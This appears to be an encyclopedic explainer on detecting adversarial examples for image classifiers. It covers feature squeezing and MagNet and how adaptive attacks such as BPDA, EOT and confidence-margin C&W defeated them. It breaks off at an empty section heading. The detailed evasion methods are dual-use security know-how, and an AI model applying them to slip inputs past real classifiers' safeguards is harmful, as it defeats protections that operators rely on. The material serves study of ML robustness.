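# Detecting adversarial examples by noise and input squeezing, and how adaptive attacks defeated the detectors

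## Adversarial examples, detectors and attackers who know the detector

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, by a small amount, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the standard case, an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a truck so that an image classifier labels it a frog, though a person still sees a truck. Researchers described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and most of the work since has concerned images. Other systems have the same weakness, and some face real attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the examples of a malicious file that passes a malware filter and an advertisement that an ad blocker classifies as ordinary content.

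Researchers made slow progress on classifiers that label adversarial examples correctly, and by 2017 several groups had turned to detectors, which looked easier to build. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a test that accepts an input or rejects it as adversarial. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) mention that an alarm could prompt a drone to return to base, or an online service to bar the client who sent the suspect input. One family of detectors alters each input slightly, with random noise, coarser colours or smoothing, and raises an alarm if the classifier's prediction changes too much. These detectors caught nearly all adversarial examples from some standard attacks, but when researchers later tested some of the detectors fully, most failed against attackers who knew how they worked.

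### Measuring a small change

To a classifier an image x is a list of numbers, each between 0 and 1. The network computes a raw score for every class, the logit, and a last step (the softmax function) converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The label C(x) is the class with the highest score. If the true label is y, then an altered image x′ is an adversarial example when

C(x′) ≠ y and D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

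The distortion D is the size of the change, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. A targeted attack has the stricter goal of making C(x′) = t, where t is a wrong class chosen in advance.

Most papers take D to be one of three norms. CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, makes it easiest to see what each norm permits. Each image is 32 pixels by 32, or 1,024 pixels, and is stored as 3,072 numbers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured how much they had to distort such an image to make a network with a modest 80 per cent accuracy assign it to a randomly chosen wrong class. They succeeded on every image they tried.

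| Norm | What it measures | Mean distortion needed | What a budget of that size permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of pixels changed | 13 | Any new colour for 13 pixels, no change to the other 1,011 |
| L2 | Euclidean distance: the square root of the summed squared changes | 0.33 | One number shifted by a third of its range, or all 3,072 shifted by about 0.006 each |
| L∞ | Largest change to any single number | 0.013 | Every number shifted by up to about 3 of its 255 brightness steps |

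Later papers often allow L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, which are still hard to see but more than twice as large as this attack needed on average.

None of these norms matches human perception well. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded attacker a highly limited model of real threats. They still use it because it is precisely defined, and because a system that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

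### Two standard attacks

Both attacks that recur in this literature use gradients. They hold the network's weights fixed, compute how a loss changes with each number in the image, and adjust the image accordingly. Training also uses gradients, but it computes how a loss changes with the weights and adjusts those instead.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, fixes the budget and looks for the worst outcome inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its L∞ version as

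xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign ∇L(xₖ, y) ).

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss L, which is high when the network gives the true label y a low probability. It then moves every number up or down by a small step α, whichever raises the loss, and the projection Π pulls back any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value. Then it repeats. With a budget of 8 brightness steps and α equal to 2, a value that begins at 100 and that the gradient keeps pushing upwards goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and stays there. (The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes one step of size ε and stops.)

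Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds the point with the highest loss by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It reached many different peaks, but their losses were nearly the same. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner, the C&W attack, works the other way round. It fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest distortion that produces it. In its L2 form it minimises

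‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( m(x′) − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Here Z(x′)ₜ is the logit of the target class and m(x′) is the highest logit among all the other classes. The constant c weights the penalty for missing the target. For a given c, the attack runs gradient descent on the whole sum. If the result misses the target class, the attack raises c; if it hits, the attack lowers c to try to find an example closer to the original. Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps in each, when they compared loss functions.

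The number κ is the confidence margin. If κ is 0, ℓ reaches its minimum of 0 as soon as the target class's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes. Changing the image further only increases the distance term, so the best solution lies practically on the decision boundary, where the two classes tie. An image that started with logits of 9 for truck and 2 for frog might end at 5.5 for truck and 5.6 for frog. If κ is 5, the attack has to continue until frog leads by 5, which requires more distortion. PGD has no such stopping point and keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped.

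An example that has only just crossed the boundary is fragile. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that with κ at 0 any slight further perturbation may restore a correct label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner blurred images by replacing each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and 80 per cent of the low-confidence examples no longer fooled the network. High-confidence examples could survive the blur, but they required about three times the distortion.

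### The common form of the detectors

That fragility suggests a test. Let T be some mild operation on an image, such as adding noise, cutting the number of colour levels or taking local medians, and let F(x) be the network's list of class probabilities. The detector runs the network on both the image and its altered copy and reduces the difference to one number, the detection statistic:

s(x) = d( F(x), F(T(x)) ), with rejection if s(x) > τ.

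Xu and colleagues define d as the sum of the absolute differences between the two probability vectors, which ranges from 0 to 2. With three classes, an ordinary image whose probabilities change from (0.90, 0.10, 0.00) to (0.85, 0.15, 0.00) scores 0.10. An adversarial image whose probabilities change from (0.10, 0.90, 0.00) to (0.80, 0.20, 0.00) scores 1.40. If T is random, the detector can average over several draws. Some detectors compare logits instead of probabilities, or count how often the label changes, but they still compare the model's outputs on the original and transformed inputs.

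Xu and colleagues set the threshold τ using only legitimate images, choosing a value that no more than 5 per cent of them exceed. The designer therefore needs no attacks to train on. The threshold limits false alarms, but it does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of attacks.

### Why a 5 per cent false positive rate is expensive

The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects by mistake. A lower τ raises both. (Papers often plot one against the other for every possible τ, and call the result an ROC curve.)

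Suppose a service receives 100,000 images a day, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The detector catches 95 of the adversarial images, but it also rejects 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Of the 5,090 images it rejects, fewer than 2 in 100 are adversarial.

Laboratory tests hide this problem because they usually contain about as many attacks as ordinary images. Xu and colleagues used 1,000 of each for MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. On such a mixture, the same two rates would mean that 950 of every 1,000 alarms were genuine. Security researchers call overlooking this difference the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) traces the warning about it in network intrusion detection to a paper that Stefan Axelsson published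 in 2000, and finds that the field still underestimates how low a false alarm rate has to be. Even a rate of 1 per cent can be too high. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks with 1 per cent false positives. With one attack for every hundred ordinary inputs, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones.

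For these reasons, Carlini and Wagner asked authors to report at least the detection rate at a 1 per cent false positive rate. Many detector papers still report it at 5 per cent, which is fair for comparing detectors but a poor guide to whether anyone could use one in practice.

### What the attacker knows

Attackers vary in how much they know about the classifier and how much they know about the detector. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a survey by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), usefully treats the two kinds of knowledge separately.

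An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and weights, so they can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries, or train a substitute model and attack that instead. Substitutes work because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that images that fool one network also fool another trained separately for the same task.

A static attack targets the classifier without accounting for the detector. An adaptive attacker knows that the detector exists and how it works, and designs the input to get past both. An attack can be white-box with respect to the classifier and still be static, so a high detection rate against "white-box attacks" may show only that the detector catches static attacks.

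Security practitioners assume that attackers will adapt to a defence. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply this rule to defences against adversarial examples, arguing that nobody can count on keeping a defence's algorithm hidden, even from an attacker with only black-box access. They allow small secrets if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot work them out from queries. Noise that a detector draws afresh for each input qualifies, as long as the attacker is allowed to know its distribution. A fixed vector added to the network's output would not qualify, because an attacker could recover it by subtraction.

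Some real attackers surely know far less than this, but a detector that stops only those attackers loses its value once somebody describes it. Carlini and colleagues regard success against static attacks as necessary but of very little use as evidence. They also express regret over Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study, which included an attacker unaware of the defence purely to show that some detectors failed even against that. Later authors cited the study as a reason to test against nothing stronger.

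One of the ten detectors in the same study was a second neural network trained to tell adversarial digits from ordinary ones. It caught 98 per cent of static C&W attacks on MNIST. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and detector together, they succeeded every time, and the mean L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. The blurring defence, which averages over 3 × 3 squares, did even worse. The averaging amounts to one more layer at the front of the network, so they ran the C&W attack on the network with that layer included, and it needed no extra distortion.

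Adaptive testing has since become normal, though the tests are often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, although almost all of these had come with adaptive tests.

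### One loss for two obstacles

An adaptive attacker needs an image that gets the wrong label, passes the detector and stays within the budget:

C(x′) = t, s(x′) ≤ τ, D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The middle condition makes the attacker's job harder, though less so than a defender might hope. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector robust up to ε could be turned into a classifier with similar robustness up to ε/2, although the classifier would be too slow to use in practice.

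The usual method folds the first two conditions into one loss and leaves the third to the projection step of PGD:

minimise L(x′, t) + λ · ( s(x′) − τ ), over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

L(x′, t) is now small when the network gives the target label, so the attack uses gradient descent. The weight λ balances the two aims. If λ is too large, the attack produces images that evade the detector but keep their correct label. If it is too small, the images get the wrong label but the detector flags them. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses up its budget on a condition it has already met. They add that the right λ may differ between the start and end of a search.

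Their remedy removes λ. At each step, the attack follows the classifier's gradient if the label is not yet t, and the detector's gradient if it is. A refined version also removes the part of each step that would undo progress on the other aim. One of their four targets was a detector that plants decoy weaknesses in the network and flags inputs that exploit them. Its designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues succeeded 100 per cent of the time under the same distortion bound, with the false positive rate at 5 per cent.

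### Getting a gradient through rounding and randomness

All this assumes that s(x′) has a useful gradient, but detectors in this family use many operations that interfere with it. Rounding produces a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Random noise changes the gradient on every run. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) set out the workarounds that have been standard since.

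For rounding they introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attack runs the true operation g when it computes the network's output, and substitutes a smooth stand-in only when it computes the gradient. Since a rounded or filtered image stays close to the original, the stand-in can simply be the identity function, whose slope is 1. For one pixel:

- Forward: the value 0.60 rounds to 0.5, and at 0.5 the network's loss has a gradient of, say, −0.3.
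- Backward: the true slope of the rounding step is 0 and would wipe out the −0.3; BPDA uses 1 instead, and the attack receives −0.3.

The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes made the attack far weaker or useless.

Randomness calls for Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, which averages the gradient over many draws. It rests on the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

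- Three draws of noise give one pixel the gradients +0.4, −0.1 and +0.3.
- The attack follows their mean, +0.2, where a single unlucky draw would have sent it the wrong way.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints, with the change in viewpoint as the random transformation. A detector's noise is another random transformation, so an attack on a detector that both rounds and adds noise can use BPDA for the rounding and EOT for the noise.

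Athalye and colleagues tested their techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and of those, six failed completely and one failed in part. The paper also lists signs of the problem, such as black-box attacks that outperform white-box ones, or a success rate that does not rise when the attacker is allowed larger changes. The simplest check is to remove the limit on changes altogether. An attacker who can change every pixel freely can turn any image into any other, so the success rate should reach 100 per cent, and a lower rate means the attack is faulty.

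## Feature squeezing, which compares an image with a coarser copy

Feature squeezing is the best-known detector of this family. A colour photograph with 8 bits per channel can show about 16 million colours, far more than anyone needs to recognise a truck. The unneeded colours give an attacker more ways to change the image without a person noticing. Xu and colleagues therefore "squeeze" each image into a coarser copy. Many slightly different images map to the same copy, so a faint perturbation often disappears. They presented the final version of their work at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2018.

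For the method to work, squeezing must undo enough of the perturbation to change the prediction on an adversarial image while leaving the prediction on an ordinary image nearly unchanged. No single squeezer does both for every kind of attack, so the detector uses two or three.

### The three squeezers

The simplest one reduces colour depth. To keep i bits per value, it computes

Q(x) = round( x · (2ⁱ − 1) ) / (2ⁱ − 1),

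which leaves 2ⁱ evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1. With one bit there are two levels, black and white, and the cutoff between them lies at 0.5. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.10 to 0.40, it still rounds to 0, and the copy shows no trace of the change. In fact no change of 0.30 can alter the rounded value of a pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80. Handwritten digits consist mostly of such pixels, so one bit suits them well. The accuracy of the MNIST classifier fell only from 99.43 to 99.33 per cent.

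Photographs need more levels, so the final detector for CIFAR-10 keeps 5 bits, which gives 32 levels about 0.032 apart. If a value sits exactly on a level, rounding removes any change of up to 0.016, or 4 of the 255 brightness steps. If it sits near the midpoint between two levels, even a tiny change can move it to a different level, and rounding then enlarges the change. For example, 0.048 rounds to 0.032, but 0.049 rounds to 0.065.

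The second squeezer is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. In the 2 × 2 version, the pixel is at the lower right of its window, and the filter takes the larger of the two middle values. Suppose an attacker turns one pixel in a dark area white, so that a window holds 0.20, 0.22, 0.25 and 1.00. The filter returns 0.25, as it would if the altered pixel were 0.30. The filter is therefore well suited to countering L0 attacks, which change few pixels but can change each by any amount. Rounding does not remove such a change, because a white pixel stays white. When Xu and colleagues ran the L0 version of the C&W attack on CIFAR-10, rounding to 4 bits restored the correct label in at most 10 per cent of cases, while the median filter restored it in at least 85 per cent.

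The third squeezer, non-local means, also smooths the image. It replaces each small patch with the average of similar patches from a larger window, even if they are not adjacent. This cancels noise that averages to zero and keeps edges fairly sharp. The CIFAR-10 version compares 3 × 3 pixel patches within a 13 × 13 window. Xu and colleagues did not use this squeezer on MNIST because similar patches are hard to find in images of digits.

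Xu and colleagues advise against classifying only the squeezed copy, although this would be simpler than comparing predictions. Squeezing can reduce accuracy, and the median filter alone lowers it on CIFAR-10 from 94.84 to 89.29 per cent. Without the comparison, a squeezer also gives an attacker a new way to fool the classifier. An image whose pixels are all either 0.49 or 0.51 looks uniformly grey to a person, but one-bit rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants. A detector that compares predictions easily detects this, since the network gives very different predictions for the grey image and the picture.

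### The score and its threshold

Each squeezer Tⱼ yields one distance between probability vectors, the sum of absolute differences described earlier. The detector keeps the largest:

s(x) = maxⱼ ‖ F(x) − F(Tⱼ(x)) ‖₁.

Suppose the network's prediction is (0.9, 0.1) on an image, (0.85, 0.15) on the rounded copy and (0.2, 0.8) on the median-filtered copy. The copies' distances from the original prediction are 0.10 and 1.4. The detector uses the larger distance and rejects the image because 1.4 exceeds the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402.

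Taking the maximum makes sense if different squeezers undo different attacks and one large shift is enough to detect an attack. But the most destructive squeezer then also determines the score of ordinary images, which raises the threshold. Xu and colleagues used one threshold for all the squeezers in a detector but expected separate thresholds to work better.

The thresholds vary widely between datasets. Half the score is the amount of probability that squeezing moves from some classes to others. On MNIST, with a threshold of 0.0029, the detector flags an image if about 0.15 per cent of the probability moves. On CIFAR-10 it flags an image only if 57 per cent moves, because about one ordinary photograph in twenty shifts by that much when squeezed. An attacker can therefore get a CIFAR-10 image past the detector even if squeezing changes its predicted label. For example, predictions of (0.75,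 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) differ by only 1.0, which is below the threshold of about 1.14.

### Results against static attacks

Xu and colleagues tested the detector against eleven static attacks. The three untargeted attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), its iterative version BIM (PGD without the random starting point), and DeepFool, which searches for a nearby decision boundary. The other eight came from four targeted methods, the C&W attack in each of its three norms and an older L0 attack called JSMA. The researchers aimed each of these methods at two wrong classes, the one that follows the true class in the list ("next") and the one to which the network gave the lowest probability. They ran the tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

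| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit, 2 × 2 median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5 bits, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

These figures come from few images. Some attacks are slow (one took 16 minutes per ImageNet picture), so Xu and colleagues ran each on only 100 images per dataset. They used half of all the examples to set the threshold, which left about 50 images for measuring each attack's detection rate, and fewer where the attack had failed to fool the classifier. A single image can therefore change the rate by about two percentage points. The ImageNet false positive rate is also imprecise. A threshold that kept false positives under 5 per cent on one half of the ordinary images produced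 8.33 per cent on the other. Xu and colleagues set the threshold without using any attacks, but they chose the squeezers by trying several combinations and reporting the one that did best across these attacks.

The detector also flagged 20 to 25 per cent of attempts that failed to fool the classifier. This could help an online service spot an attacker who is still searching for an image that works.

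The detector did much worse than its averages on two attacks, FGSM and BIM. On CIFAR-10 it caught only 20.8 per cent of successful FGSM examples and 55.0 per cent of BIM examples, compared with at least 98 per cent for every version of the C&W attack. On ImageNet it caught 43.4 per cent for FGSM and 64.4 per cent for BIM. This surprised Xu and colleagues because FGSM and BIM are older and cruder than the C&W attack. They suspected that these attacks escape detection because they make larger changes to the image, while squeezers remove only small ones.

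That explanation fits FGSM, whose mean L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 was about three times that of the L2 C&W attack, but it does not fit BIM. In the paper's measurements, BIM changed the images less than the L∞ C&W attack did, both in L∞ (0.008 against 0.012) and in L2 (0.37 against 0.45), yet it escaped detection far more often. Whether an attack is targeted may matter more than how much it changes the image. On both sets of photographs, the three untargeted attacks had the three lowest detection rates. An untargeted attack can produce whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, perhaps one that resembles the true class, and a coarser copy may well keep that label. A targeted attack has to reach a class that the image does not resemble, so it may depend more on the fine detail that squeezing removes.

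Feature squeezing remains weak against simple gradient attacks. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) used a version of it as a baseline for static attacks on CIFAR-10. It correctly labelled 86.0 per cent of images as ordinary or adversarial when the attack was C&W, 74.4 per cent for PGD and 60.9 per cent for FGSM.

### A learned squeezer: the comparison with MagNet

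Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen independently developed a similar detector, *MagNet* (2017). It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. Like feature squeezing, MagNet needs no adversarial examples for training. It rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. On CIFAR-10 it also compares the classifier's predictions on the two versions, which amounts to feature squeezing with a learned squeezer. If an image passes, the classifier receives the rebuilt version, in the hope that rebuilding has removed any perturbation too small to detect.

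To compare the two fairly, Xu and colleagues raised their own thresholds until both detectors had the same false positive rate.

| Dataset | False positive rate of both | Feature squeezing detects | MagNet detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.88% | 50.46% |

Each detector performs better on one dataset. The table also provides the best available evidence of how feature squeezing performs near the 1 per cent false positive rate that Carlini and Wagner asked for. The share of successful static attacks it misses rises from under 2 per cent to 21 per cent on MNIST, and from 15 to 38 per cent on CIFAR-10.

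Xu and colleagues also objected that an attacker with full knowledge of MagNet would defeat it trivially, by computing gradients through the whole system. MagNet's designers had claimed security only against an attacker who knows the classifier and knows that MagNet is in use, but does not have the autoencoders' weights. Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017) disproved that claim in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained 32 autoencoders and searched for images that fooled the classifier and passed all 32. These images then defeated the defender's separately trained copy of MagNet 99 per cent of the time on MNIST and every time on CIFAR-10. The mean L2 distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

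Feature squeezing has no trained parts, so an attacker who knows which squeezers it uses can rebuild it exactly. However, its rounding hinders the attacker by blocking the gradient.

### An attack that includes the squeezers

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences can combine into a strong one. One combination they tested was an earlier version of the feature-squeezing detector. It compared the predictions on the original, rounded and median-filtered images and took the largest distance between any two. The threshold for that distance on MNIST was 0.3076. This version rounded CIFAR-10 images to 3 bits and did not use non-local means.

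He and colleagues attacked the squeezers one at a time, starting from the L2 C&W attack. The median filter was easier to attack because its output is always one of its input values, so a gradient can pass through it. They built the filter into the model under attack. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they left it out of the optimisation. After every step they rounded the current image and checked whether the network still misclassified it, and they restarted the search many times from different random perturbations. They acknowledged that this search is not guaranteed to find an image that survives rounding.

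For the full detector, they ran two copies of the network in parallel, one on the image and one on its median-filtered version, and followed the gradients of both. The rounded copy again contributed no gradient but did count towards the score, and they kept only images that scored below the threshold. Warren He (2018), in *Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples*, later described the method as optimising a substitute loss that uses differentiable approximations of the squeezers.

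The attack succeeded on every image against each squeezer in the table below and against the full detector. The table gives the mean L2 distortion.

| Dataset | No squeezing | Rounding only | 2 × 2 median only | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (1 bit) | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.57 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 (3 bits) | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.205 | 0.601 |

Nearly all the resistance to adaptive attacks came from rounding. The median filter worked well against static attacks but gave almost no protection against adaptive ones. On MNIST, a larger 5 × 5 filter even made the attack easier, with a mean distortion of 0.61.

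On CIFAR-10, the attack needed less distortion to defeat the full detector than to defeat rounding alone. But an adversarial image that passes the full detector with a low score must nearly always fool the network after rounding too, so the search against rounding must have been inefficient and missed much smaller perturbations. The distortions in the table are therefore upper limits on what an attacker needs.

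He and colleagues also tried a method that searches directly among already rounded images by optimising the probability that each pixel takes each level. It also succeeded on every image, but on MNIST it needed about twice the distortion, 7.5 instead of 3.86. Some of that distortion was unavoidable, since rounding an unmodified digit to one bit already changes it by about 2.6.

The most damaging result came from CIFAR-10, where the adversarial images that got past the full detector had a mean score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the original photographs. The altered images therefore scored as more ordinary than the real ones. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because a threshold low enough to reject the typical adversarial image would also have rejected a large share of real photographs.

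He and colleagues called the distortions small on both datasets. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where an L2 distance of 0.601 equals a change of about 3 brightness steps in every color value. It is harder to accept for MNIST, where a distance of 4.76 equals a shift of 0.17 in all 784 pixels, or about 23 pixels turned from black to white. A person would notice either change on a plain background.

### Stronger attacks that ignore the detector

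An attacker might get past the squeezers without knowing about them, by changing the image more. In an earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested the median filter alone against the three C&W attacks. It detected 99.3 per cent of the adversarial examples on MNIST with 1.7 per cent false positives, and 95.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 with 20.3 per cent false positives. They remarked that the C&W attacks are effective partly because they change images as little as possible, which also makes the changes easy to squeeze away.

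Sharma and Chen (2018) tried this in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*. They used the same networks and thresholds as the final version of feature squeezing, including non-local means on CIFAR-10, and generated examples from 100 random images per dataset. Their loss doesn't include the detector, so these are static attacks. They only raised the confidence margin κ, starting from 10, the value in the original tests. The table shows their results for the L2 C&W attack, with distortions for the untargeted version.

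| Dataset | κ | Untargeted success | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ | Success with least likely class as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 | 0% |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 0.67 | 24% |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 0.75 | 91% |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.07 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.13 | 94% |
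| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.24 | 100% |

A large margin evades the detector because of the softmax step. Suppose the wrong class leads by 30 in the logits and squeezing cuts the lead to 12. The detector compares only probabilities, and the wrong class has a probability of almost exactly 1 with either lead, so the score is close to 0. With two classes, the score stays below the MNIST threshold of 0.0029 only if the lead after squeezing is about 6.5 or more. On CIFAR-10, an image passes even if squeezing leaves the two classes tied, because the score is then at most 1.0, which is below the threshold.

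The CIFAR-10 results at κ = 10 also support the idea that targeted attacks made the detector look better than it was. With the original setting, the untargeted C&W attack got past the detector 32 per cent of the time, while both targeted versions failed every time. The main feature squeezing experiments had included only the targeted versions.

Sharma and Chen's second attack, EAD, adds an L1 term (the sum of all absolute changes) to the C&W loss, which favours altering fewer pixels. It did better than C&W on MNIST, with 80 per cent untargeted success at κ = 20. Sharma and Chen also ran an iterative version of FGSM with increasing budgets. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on every image once the L∞ distortion reached 0.07, or 18 brightness steps. On MNIST it needed 0.9, which visibly damages the digits.

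Sharma and Chen describe the distortion of their C&W and EAD examples as visually minimal, but on CIFAR-10 it was still considerable. Reaching 96 per cent untargeted success took about five times the L2 distortion of the weakest setting, and the change of 18 brightness steps was more than double the 8 that later papers usually allow. He et al. had earlier fooled their CIFAR-10 detector every time with an L2 distortion of only 0.601. They attacked a different network and an easier detector, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that an attacker who takes the squeezers into account can succeed with much less distortion.

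### The designers' reply

Xu and colleagues answered He and colleagues in the final version of their paper. They ran He and colleagues' attack code against their own MNIST network and current detector. The detector's threshold of 0.0029 is about a hundred times stricter than the 0.3076 in the original attack. The attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent to 68 per cent for untargeted attacks, 44 per cent with the next class as target and 24 per cent with the least likely class. The attack took about 20 seconds per image, 60 times as long as the ordinary C&W attack.

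They then objected to using the success rate as a measure, because the attack could change a pixel by any amount. Many of the successful images looked unrecognisable or plainly suspicious, and the largest change to any pixel in an image averaged between 0.79 and 0.89. So they clipped the perturbations at various limits. At 0.3, the usual L∞ limit for MNIST, the untargeted attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time and neither targeted attack ever did.

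Their last proposal was to draw a new random cutoff for one-bit rounding each time, so that the attacker cannot know exactly which copy the network will see. They drew the cutoff from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625, then tested an attacker who prepares for this by attacking three cutoffs (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) at once. The success rates below were all measured with no limit on distortion.

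| Attack goal | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff, same attack | Random cutoff, attack on three cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Next class | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Least likely class | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

Attacking three cutoffs at once recovered more than half of the lost success rate in the first two rows. In the last row, it succeeded slightly more often against the random detector than the original attack had against the fixed one. But it also distorted the images more. The mean L2 distance of successful untargeted examples rose from 2.80 to 3.63, and Xu and colleagues again judged many of the images unrecognisable. Three fixed cutoffs only crudely approximate the detector's actual distribution, so an attack that averaged over many fresh draws, as EOT does, would probably recover more.

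### Who was right, dataset by dataset

On MNIST the reply is right in part. The adaptive attack's lower success rates without a limit on distortion are weak evidence about the detector, because Sharma and Chen beat the same detector on the same network with an attack not designed to evade it. At κ = 20, their EAD attack succeeded 80, 65 and 78 per cent of the time for the three goals, compared with 68, 44 and 24 per cent for the adaptive attack, and had slightly lower mean L2 distortion in each case. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a static one, so these results suggest that the adaptive attack searched poorly, probably because it skipped the rounding step when computing gradients.

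The result with changes capped at 0.3 is more believable, although the test behind it was also weak. Xu and colleagues took an attack designed to minimise L2 distortion, which does not limit the change to each pixel, and clipped its changes to fit the cap. A proper test would build the cap into the search, as PGD does. Still, there is good reason to expect the detector to do well under this cap. The attacker cannot change the rounded value of any pixel that starts below 0.20 or above 0.80, and so can affect the one-bit copy only through the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes. If there are too few of these to change the copy's label, the network still classifies the copy as the true digit, and any image it misclassifies before rounding gets a high score. Static tests support this expectation. With one-bit rounding in front of the MNIST classifier, and no detector, accuracy under FGSM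 at a budget of 0.3 was still 93 per cent.

None of this holds for CIFAR-10. With 5 bits the levels are 0.032 apart, and the common budget of 8 brightness steps, or 0.031, is enough to push almost any value to a neighbouring level. An attacker can therefore change the rounded copy nearly as freely as the image itself. The loose threshold also helps the attacker. He and colleagues' examples had a mean score of 0.168, well below it. Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, because they had no version of non-local means that worked inside the attack code. He and colleagues' detector lacked this squeezer, so their attack left it untested. Sharma and Chen attacked a detector that included it and, with enough distortion, defeated it every time.

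The missing gradients ceased to be an obstacle soon afterwards. BPDA, which appeared in 2018, gives an attacker a usable gradient for both rounding and non-local means. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) sets out an attack on the complete detector that uses it. The attack runs PGD on

L(x′) = cross-entropy( F(x′), t ) + Σⱼ ‖ F(x′) − F(Tⱼ(x′)) ‖₁,

where the cross-entropy is the classifier's loss for the target label t, and the sum covers all three squeezers. Every part of this loss pulls on the image at each step, including the rounded copy, which He and colleagues could only check after the fact. The reply of 2018 faced no attack of this kind.

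The ImageNet evidence comes only from static attacks, because neither the designers nor the two attacking teams ran an adaptive attack on that dataset. The ImageNet threshold of 1.2128 leaves an attacker slightly more room than the CIFAR-10 threshold does.

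## Dropout uncertainty, which compares predictions from randomly thinned networks

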